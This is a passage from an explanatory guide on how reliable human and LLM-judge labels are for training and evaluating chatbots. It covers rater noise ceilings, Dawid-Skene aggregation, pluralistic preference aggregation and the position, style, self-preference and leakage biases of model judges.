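The limits of the scale may also produce part of the correlation. Suppose a lenient rater scores five prompts on one theme 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. A strict rater sees the same differences but would score everything 30 points higher. The scale stops at 100, so the strict rater's scores are 60, 75, 90, 100 and 100. Their variance is 240, compared with 450 for the lenient rater, so the strict rater looks more consistent. Dividing by each person's overall variation removes some of this effect, but not all if that person's scores reach 100 more often in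 some themes than in others.

In the paper's detailed results, filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm verdict on 11.3% of prompts, not the 18.6% given in its most striking claim. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the group scored it above the midpoint. Compared with groups drawn from all raters, groups from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and groups from the less consistent half did so on 11. Only the sum of the two counts, 28 prompts or 18.7%, is close to the published figure.

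Some verdicts would have changed anyway, because two random halves of the same raters can reach opposite verdicts when opinion on a prompt is almost evenly divided. The paper doesn't report how often that would happen. A changed verdict also doesn't show which group was right. The researchers acknowledge they haven't tested whether filtering improves a trained reward model.

Their recommendation to test raters is sound even though their estimates are shaky. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. For a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would cost $250. The developer should use the results to examine both raters and items more closely before removing anyone. In the PluriHarms data, inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, and neither demographics nor personality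 predicted it well enough to screen people in advance.

### The ceiling on any measured correlation

Unreliable labels also limit how well a model judge can appear to perform. Suppose each human score $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$ and a random error that has nothing to do with $T$. The reliability $\rho$ is the share of the variation in $X$ that comes from $T$, and it equals the correlation between two raters who make independent errors of the same size. The correlation between the true scores and one rater's scores is then:

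$$\operatorname{corr}(T, X) = \frac{\operatorname{var}(T)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(T)\operatorname{var}(X)}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

If the correlation $\rho$ between two raters' scores is 0.5, a judge that gave every item its true score would correlate with either rater at 0.71. A real judge that reaches 0.60 is at about 85% of that maximum. Averaging several raters' scores raises the maximum because their errors partly cancel. The average of $k$ raters' scores has reliability $k\rho/(1+(k-1)\rho)$.

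| Raters averaged | Reliability | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Percent agreement has a similar ceiling. If raters make random errors 16% of the time, they agree with one another on 73% of pairs, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 84%. A judge that agrees with raters on 78% of pairs would be right on about 91%. A judge can therefore agree with raters more often than they agree with one another and still make many mistakes.

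On items where people have no settled opinion, no judge can predict their labels better than chance. If raters guess on a fifth of the test pairs and are always right on the others, a perfect judge will score 90%. The missing 10% comes from the raters' guesses rather than the judge's errors, so a developer who tried to raise the score by training would be fitting the judge to those guesses.

The ceiling holds only if the judge and the raters make unrelated errors. Suppose both give higher scores to longer replies, whatever their quality. The judge can then correlate with the raters more strongly than a perfect judge would, because it also matches their mistakes. Some researchers divide a judge's correlation by the ceiling to estimate how well it tracks the truth, but in this case the correction would inflate the biased judge's score further.

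## Combining several people's labels

When several people label the same item, a developer usually keeps the answer that most of them gave. Suppose five raters each pick the better of two replies 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that at least three are right is:

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 0.94$$

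The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five raters are right. With eleven such raters, the majority would be right 99% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when each rater is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

### How shared mistakes shrink a panel

Raters who all like long replies will be wrong together whenever the longer reply is worse. Averaging their labels then removes less error than their number suggests. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one rater's errors and $\rho$ the correlation between any two raters' errors. The average error of $n$ raters has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1+(n-1)\rho)$, while the average of $m$ independent raters has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

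$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Raters | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |

When raters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of raters reduces the variance of the error no more than averaging two independent ones. Suppose the five raters judge half the pairs independently but all follow the same cue, such as length, on the other half. Each is still right 80% of the time on both halves, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The majority is now right 87% of the time instead of 94%, and the majority of thousands of such raters would be right only 90% of the time.

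The formula describes how noisy an average is, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a vote. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula is exact for raw errors only if every rater's errors vary by the same amount, which for right-or-wrong labels means the raters are about equally accurate.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, taking the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of the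 shared errors were probably defensible answers, because Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most.

A panel can outperform each of its members even when its effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt did so, though it was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Human panels may work the same way, but a developer needs items with known answers to measure how strongly people's errors are correlated.

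Shared errors also make published results look more certain than they are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that treating the votes of ten model judges as independent understated the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85, so the margin of error should have been about 1.7 times as wide. Counting each preference pair as one observation, however many judges voted on it, avoids this mistake.

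### Estimating each rater's errors

Majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. In the late 1970s, Dawid and Skene introduced a method that estimates the right answers and the raters' accuracy together. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls it one of the most influential models in crowdsourcing. For labels of "harmful" and "safe", it works like this:

1. Guess the answers, for example by taking a majority vote on each reply.
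2. Treat those guesses as correct and estimate an error table for each rater: how often the rater flags harmful replies, and how often the rater flags safe ones. Estimate the overall share of harmful replies too.
3. Use the error tables to calculate a new probability that each reply is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose step 2 suggests that 20% of replies are harmful. The first rater flags 90% of the harmful replies and 5% of the safe ones. The other two are less careful, and each flags 60% of the harmful replies and 30% of the safe ones. For a reply that only the first rater flagged, step 3 compares two products:

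$$\text{harmful: } 0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.029 \qquad \text{safe: } 0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.020$$

The reply is harmful with probability $0.029/(0.029+0.020)$, or about 60%, so the careful rater outweighs the other two. In the next round, the reply counts as 60% harmful and 40% safe. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes a simpler version that picks the more probable answer each time.

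The method needs many labels from each rater. With $L$ possible labels, each rater's error table has $L(L-1)$ separate numbers to estimate, which is 2 for a yes/no question but 20 for a five-point scale. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that estimating a full table often leads to overfitting on small datasets. A developer with few labels can instead estimate a single accuracy figure for each rater.

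The method also assumes that every item has one true answer and that, given that answer, raters' errors are independent. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states two further assumptions, that a rater's behaviour stays constant and that a response depends on the item only through its true label. Together, these imply that a given rater finds every harmful reply equally easy to spot. That is false if some replies contain threats and others recommend aspirin to someone who shouldn't take it.

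Suppose nine parents and one doctor label medical advice, and the parents tend to miss the same dangers. Step 1 treats the parents' view as correct, step 2 rates the doctor as inaccurate, and step 3 gives the doctor less weight. Repeating the steps reinforces the mistake. The developer can prevent this by including items with known answers and keeping those answers fixed.

The method's reported gains depend on whether its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested it on simulated raters and found it six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote when some raters were adversarial, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more accurate when none were. The simulated votes were independent, as the method requires. Kohli's panel of real model judges made correlated errors. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most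 11% of the gap between that panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers.

### When a consistent minority looks careless

A method that assumes one true answer will count a different opinion as an error. Suppose a fifth of the raters consider jokes about religion harmful, the rest don't, and 30% of the replies contain such jokes. A rater from the minority who makes no mistakes will still agree with the majority on only 70% of replies. Dawid–Skene will therefore estimate a high false-alarm rate for this rater. Because it uses only one error table per rater, it will also give less weight to the rater's warnings about dangerous medical advice.

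Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. As they increased the share of items on which the groups held opposite views, majority vote, Dawid–Skene and three related methods kept recovering the majority's answers but missed more of the minority's. This was unavoidable because these methods give only one answer per item, which can't match both groups when their views are opposite.

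NUTMEG estimates a separate true answer for each group and judges raters against their own group. Its estimates of how careful raters were correlated at 0.81 with how careful they actually were, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a descendant of Dawid–Skene. NUTMEG was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, partly because some items had too few minority raters to tell a real difference from carelessness.

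The simulation suited NUTMEG because members of each group shared one opinion on every item and gave a different label only when they were careless. Members of real groups disagree more. In the PluriHarms study, people's backgrounds and values explained little of the variation in harm ratings, so if raters were grouped by age or gender, most real differences of opinion could be within groups, and NUTMEG would still count them as errors.

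### The vote hidden in preference training

Developers who train a reward model often pool everyone's preference pairs without holding an explicit vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what voting rule this pooling amounts to. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed.

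They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer reply A, which omits the grant, and 40% badly need reply B, which includes it. The table gives invented scores for how much each reply benefits each group.

| | Reply A, without grant information | Reply B, with grant information |
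|---|---|---|
| Wealthier users (60%) | 6 | 5 |
| Poorer users (40%) | 0 | 10 |
| Average benefit | 3.6 | 7.0 |

If 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 40% prefer B by 10, B is better on average by 3.4 units. But the preference labels record only that A won 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a score for A that is 0.41 higher than B's, and training on that score favours A. The result would be the same if the minority preferred B by 1,000 units.

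With more than two replies, the rule is a Borda count, which ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data in which every pair of options is equally likely to appear. Minimising the usual penalty makes each option's predicted wins equal its observed wins:

$$\sum_{b} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side rises with $r_a$, so an option that wins more often gets a higher score. (If some option wins every comparison, the scores would grow without limit, so the proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the ranking by wins unchanged.)

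*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other option head to head. Suppose the developer adds reply C, which has a long section on the grant. The wealthier users rank the replies A, B, C, and the poorer users rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
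| A, no grant information | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B, short note | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C, long section | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A still beats both alternatives, but B now has the highest score. Adding a reply that nobody ranks first changed the winner, so the choice of replies to compare can matter as much as the choice of raters. Raters can also gain by lying. If the wealthier users falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win again.

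Actual training only approximates this result because developers compare just a few of the possible replies to each prompt, and the model that writes the replies changes as they collect data. Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that if people's scores vary around the average in the same way for every option, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average benefit. They prove that without such an assumption, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

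### Can strength of preference be compared?

The calculation that favoured B assumed that one unit means the same for both groups. Economists have long objected that there is no common scale for comparing how much different people want something. Ratings don't provide one, because raters use scales differently. If the developer rescales everyone's scores so that each person's preferred reply is 1 unit better, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

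However, the developer may not need an exact comparison. B has the higher average benefit whenever the minority's stake is more than 1.5 times the majority's, because $0.4 \times 1.5 = 0.6$. Evidence beyond the ratings can help show whether it is. For example, missing a grant that would pay for college harms a student far more than reading an unnecessary paragraph does. The objection is stronger when two groups disagree about a joke or a political opinion, because there is no such outside evidence.

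Giving more weight to stronger preferences also rewards people who exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A Borda count tends to give extreme views less weight, which they say may be good or bad depending on the case.

### Keeping more than one answer

A developer can keep the distribution of labels instead of reducing it to a single label. If seven of ten raters call a reply harmful, the training target is 0.7, and a model trained on it should predict that 70% of raters would call the reply harmful. But the distribution also includes raters' mistakes. If everyone thinks a reply is safe but a tenth of raters choose between "safe" and "harmful" at random, about 5% of the labels will be "harmful".

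*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three aims a developer might have: presenting a range of reasonable views in one reply, adopting a particular perspective on request, and matching the distribution of views in a population. Matching the distribution is useful for predicting how the public would answer a survey, but it can serve individual users badly. Suppose 30% of bereaved users want a religious reply and 70% want a secular one. A chatbot that gave religious replies to a random 30% of these users and secular replies to the rest would satisfy 58% of them. Always giving the secular reply would satisfy 70%, and asking each user could satisfy nearly everyone.

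To give people what they want, a developer can predict labels for each group or each person. This requires enough labels from each, and correctly chosen groups. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) discusses a method that uses a different language model to represent each community and weights the models' outputs by population share, but objects that the method assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

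Even if nobody recorded who gave each label, a reward model can still estimate a range of scores for a reply instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic data that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. An ordinary single-score model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. When replies were ranked by the low end of their ranges, one version that estimated ranges preferred the harmful reply on 13.4%. On ordinary prompts, it chose the more helpful reply 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the single-score model. The researchers did not test chatbots trained with these reward models.

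Another approach protects the worst-off group by choosing the reply whose lowest group score is highest. In the grant example, this favours B, because its lowest score is 5 and A's is 0. Chua and colleagues mention MaxMin-RLHF, a training method with similar group-aware aims. The rule requires scores to be comparable across groups, and it can let a very small group decide the outcome. A group with few raters may also have the lowest score by chance.

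### Testing ways to combine ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared five ways of combining ratings by training models on the combined ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies on toxicity and four other qualities, producing 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–reply pairs. About three people rated each pair on a five-point scale, and their scores differed 85.3% of the time.

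The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven small models with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Labels used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

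Ali and colleagues report that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote, and conclude that disagreement between raters is useful information. But keeping every rating also gave the models about three times as many labels as majority vote, while requiring full agreement discarded most of the items. Training set size could therefore explain much of the difference between the three methods.

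Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority vote because both give one label per item, and averaging did clearly better. Majority vote may have done badly because three people using a five-point scale often give three different scores. The researchers broke such ties at random, so the "majority" label was often one person's rating, and majority vote did about as well as a single rater. This is a good reason not to use majority vote with few raters and many possible answers, but it is weak evidence about yes/no labels.

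A lower toxicity score also doesn't show that a model represents the people who disagreed. Another model produced the score. The researchers checked that model against human experts on only 50 replies, and it agreed with them 85% of the time.

The study did find some effects of who supplied the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, a smaller difference than the 0.084 between keeping every rating and taking the majority vote. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were also 18% lower than women's. The paper describes this as men rating replies 18% less toxic, but 18% lower odds are not the same as an 18% lower score.

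When a developer picks a single winning reply, the result can also depend heavily on how they break ties. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua and colleagues picked one winner for each of 107 Malaysian prompts. Reply A won 57 times, B 36 times and C 14 times. But at least two of the three raters accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73, and B received the most acceptances overall. Because 44 prompts had no unique winner, much of A's lead may have come from the tie-breaking rule.

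Requiring one reply to win can also penalize a reply that most people accept. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three people accepted a reply with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career. A preference pair made from those votes would train a model away from the second reply. A developer who collects acceptability labels alongside preferences can find such pairs and treat them as ties.

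## Using a language model as the rater

A model judge can label every item many times for very little money. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli made an early case for replacing crowd workers in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (2023). They used 6,183 tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media platforms moderate content. ChatGPT and MTurk workers received the same instructions for deciding whether a text was relevant, what topic it covered, how it framed the issue, and whether it supported repealing an American internet law. Judged against labels from trained political science students, ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the MTurk workers. It cost about a third of a cent per label, roughly one-thirtieth of MTurk's price.

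The result was narrower than the title suggests. Accuracy was measured against the students' labels, and only on texts where two students had agreed, which left out many of the hardest cases. Even on these texts, ChatGPT's accuracy in judging relevance ranged from 59% to 83%. It gave the same label twice for 91% to 97% of texts, while two students agreed on 79%, but the first figure compares a model with itself and the second compares two different people. The tasks also involved sorting texts into defined categories rather than deciding which reply is more helpful. Later researchers have focused more on the mistakes a model makes every time than on whether it beats cheap crowd workers.

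### Setting up a judge

A developer should choose a judge by testing it on items like the ones it will label. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 judges from nine companies, some released as recently as March 2026. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which tests how well a judge matches people's preferences between chatbot replies, but 20th on JudgeBench, where one reply is objectively correct. The judge should also be unrelated to the models it grades, for reasons given below.

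The judge needs written criteria as specific as those a person would receive, and the "tie" and "cannot judge" options. The order of the criteria can also affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that reordering them changed the top-ranked reply in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the judge with the least order bias in the study.

The developer must then decide whether to show the judge a reference answer. A paediatrician's answer that mentions the danger of aspirin would help a judge grade the advice about the feverish child. But the judge may mark down a good reply for differing from the reference, and a mistake in the reference can affect every label based on it. If the question is which reply a bereaved person would find more comforting, there is no correct answer to show.

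The judge should see each pair in both orders. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls it a "position flip" when swapping the replies changes which one the judge prefers. Suppose a developer asks the judge, five times in each order, which of two replies gives the child's parent safer advice. Reply B lists all the warning signs, while a new reply C lists fewer but advises phoning a doctor the same day.

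| Order shown | Judge picks the first reply | Judge picks the second reply | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, then C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| C, then B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A developer who used only the first order would have seen a unanimous vote for B. Repeating the question didn't help, because the order was the same each time. B won six to four overall, but the reply shown first won nine times out of ten, so the votes are poor evidence that B is safer.

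In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik uses a common rule for such cases, keeping the verdict if both orders agree and otherwise recording a tie. The developer should mark this pair as flipped, to distinguish it from pairs that the judge called equal in both orders. If many pairs flip, the judge is a poor choice for the task, even if the final win rate looks reasonable.

For each label, the developer should save the prompt, the criteria, any reference answer, the replies in the order shown, and every raw answer. The developer should also record the date, the exact model version, whether the model reasoned before answering, and its temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. They also warn that companies sometimes update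 hosted models without notice, so the same prompt may produce different labels a month later.

### Order

Norman and colleagues measured order bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favoured one position. The bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and was below 6 points for 17 of the 21 judges. If a developer used Qwen 3 8B as the judge and always put a new model's replies in the position it favours, the new model would win about 69% of comparisons with an equally good one.

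A judge can have no bias on average and still flip often, if it favours the first reply in some pairs and the second in others. Developers should measure flips as well as average bias. The median judge in the same study flipped on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

Weaker judges can be much less consistent. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues tested older open models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and reversing the order of the two replies changed the verdict on 55.4% of pairs. Random answers can't explain a rate that high. If a judge picks reply A with probability $p$ whatever the order, its two verdicts conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that three small judges gave conflicting verdicts on 25.3% to 76.2% of pairs.

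The direction of the bias can also change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually favoured the first reply on 21 of 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries, it favoured the second position in 83% of the 329 comparisons where order affected its verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured it in 87% of 908 such comparisons, although Norman and colleagues had measured its bias at only 4.1 points on chatbot replies. A developer therefore can't correct for order using a published figure from another task.

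Soumik reports that order bias is now negligible, at no more than 0.04 for five judges on a scale from −1 to 1. But he tested them on pairs of identical replies, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. One of his judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a bias of 12.5 points in Norman and colleagues' test with real replies.

### Length and style

To test for length and style bias, a developer can write two versions of a reply that have the same content and differ only in the feature being tested. Soumik did this with padded replies, about 2.8 times as long as the originals, and with replies formatted in markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, bold type and lists. An unbiased judge should call every pair a tie. His score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other version.

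| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards the longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting had a large effect on four of the five judges. To see whether markdown made the text easier to read, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while those four judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 57% and the highest judge rates. A developer can remove the formatting from both replies before judging, unless the label is meant to measure formatting too.

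The results for length are less clear. Soumik writes in one passage that all five judges preferred the shorter version, but his figures show that three preferred the longer one. When he instead cut off the end of a reply, all five chose the complete version at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise when extra length was useful.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length. But three of these judges (Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini 2.5 models) had clear length biases in Soumik's test. The results probably conflict because Norman and colleagues used ordinary replies, whose quality varies along with their length, while Soumik kept the content the same and added padding. Soumik's test is more direct, but few real replies differ only in padding. Norman and colleagues also caution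 that they used a single prompt and switched off reasoning in the models that normally reason before answering.

### Text from the judge's own family

A judge that rates its own replies highest may be biased, or its replies may really be the best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by comparing the judge's scores for its own replies with "gold" judgments of their quality. Another method is to check whether a model's replies get more support from a related judge than from unrelated ones.

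Awuni and colleagues used the second method. Each judge graded only text from other models, including one from its own family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's replies 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them an average of 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families would have made the bias look like 16 points, because Qwen's replies were better than most. The same mistake would have made the Yi judge look unbiased, because Yi's replies were weak, but it also favoured its own family by 7.6 points.

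Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. That is enough to change a ranking of similar models. In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses a model judge, the median gap between neighbours was 1.09 points.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on medical answers, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025), however, estimates that Llama 3 8B underrated its own text, while GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated theirs.

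Judges may favour replies from their own model family because the text is familiar. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability that the judge assigned to each word fragment in a reply. Fragments of replies from the judge's own family were about twice as probable as those from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated bias towards the judge's own family by 61%, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the bias.

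### Preference leakage

A judge can also be related to a model through the training data. Suppose a developer has GPT-4o write 30,000 replies, trains a small model on them, and then has GPT-4o grade the small model. The small model may have picked up GPT-4o's style, and GPT-4o may grade it higher for that. Li, Sun and colleagues named this problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025).

They gave 30,000 prompts to three large "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained separate copies of two small "student" models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each teacher's replies. Finally, the teachers judged the students against one another. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers. If each student won 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other's, its average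 would be 50% and the score would be 20%.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero score in the last row doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were fair to each other's students. It compares the two judges, so it would also be close to zero if both favoured the same student.

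For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when the judges came from older series. Leakage was only 5.2% when the teachers supplied preference labels for DPO instead of replies to imitate, so in this experiment the labels passed on much less of the teachers' taste than written replies did.

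The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' text, so asking a judge whether it recognises the author is not a useful check. A small classifier trained for this task correctly identified which of three students wrote a text 82.4% of the time. Leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the replies to remove their style.

These models are now old, but a developer can still easily create this setup accidentally by having one model write corrections, training on them, and using the same model to measure how much the replies improved. Using an unrelated model as the judge avoids the most obvious overlap, but many companies don't disclose what they trained their models on, so the developer may not know which models are unrelated.

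### Why consistency isn't validity

A judge that always picks the first reply is consistent but useless as a rater. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B came closest to this. It had the largest order bias and a reliability of 0.992 when they repeated the same items.

Several model judges can also agree with one another without agreeing with people. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues tested this on legal reasoning in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026). They had GPT-5.4 analyse free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then scored how thorough each step of the analysis was, using the court's reasoning as a reference.

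The language model judges agreed with each other more about thoroughness than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average score, at between 0.16 and 0.33. The researchers conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

The students' low alpha makes this conclusion less certain. Most of their scores were near the top of the five-point scale, and they were within one point of each other 87% of the time, so there was little variation for alpha or a correlation to measure. The unreliability of the students' scores also limits how well any judge can correlate with them. If the reliability of one student's scores is roughly 0.09, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with the average of three students. The judges were also not always more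 consistent than the students. On conciseness, the judges' alpha was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) avoids this problem with much more reliable human scores. Nine people rated 300 replies from GPT-2, a very weak model, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores of any two raters correlated at 0.967 on average, and the combined score of all nine had a reliability of 0.996. Two small judge models running on a local computer then scored every reply three times.

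| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

Noise in the human scores can't explain these low correlations. Llama was more consistent but less accurate than the other judge. Both judges are small and old by current standards, so the size of the gap may not apply to stronger models.

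### Why similar judges add little

The two judges in Tiwari's study correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than either did with people. Some of that agreement may come from shared errors. In Kohli's study, shared errors made nine judges equivalent to only about two independent ones.

Models may make similar mistakes because they learned from similar text or from one another's replies. In Awuni and colleagues' data, a panel of ten judges with the Qwen judge's preferences would still give Qwen's replies 62% support, compared with an average of about 56% across all four families. Replacing a balanced panel with other mixes of families changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

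A panel of models from several companies reduces the influence of any one model family, but it doesn't help with biases the models share. Judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all favoured markdown in Soumik's test, so a vote among them would favour it too.

### Where judges match people

Strong judges do well when one answer is clearly right. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the correct label 95.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.875, while the older Mixtral 8x22B matched it 65.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.271. Tiwari's small judges also did best on factual questions, where their scores correlated with people's at 0.592 and 0.678, compared with 0.156 and 0.132 on writing.

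Matching people's preferences is harder. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, the researchers' explanation, can't explain the whole gap, because at the one-third rate they assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages also leave out pairs that people called ties, which the kappas probably include. Soumik counted ties, and his best judge matched people on 71% of MT-Bench pairs. Judges therefore seem fairly good at picking the winner when people have a preference, but worse at recognising ties.

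Model judges can also be better at comparing systems than at scoring single replies. In the legal study, the students and the model judges ranked three prompts in the same order of quality. Raina and colleagues also report that the model judges matched the students on 96% to 98% of labels for whether a step of the legal analysis was present. But the steps were present about 98% of the time, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have done about as well.

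Model judges also partly match people when rating summaries. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), Cong, Hahn and colleagues had 17 open models rate 1,600 news summaries that crowd workers and experts had already rated. The models' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37 with those from all the human raters. The correlation rose to 0.69 with only the seven largest models and the expert ratings. Most of that increase came from using only the experts, since the seven largest models reached just 0.41 with all the human raters.

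However, the models and the people found different summaries hard to judge. The researchers counted a case as hard if its ratings were far from those expected from the summary's quality and each rater's strictness. Faithfulness to the source was hard to judge in 75% of cases for the models and 51% for people, while coherence was hard to judge in 35% of cases for the models and 57% for people. A judge that ranks summaries well overall may therefore still be unreliable at detecting invented facts.

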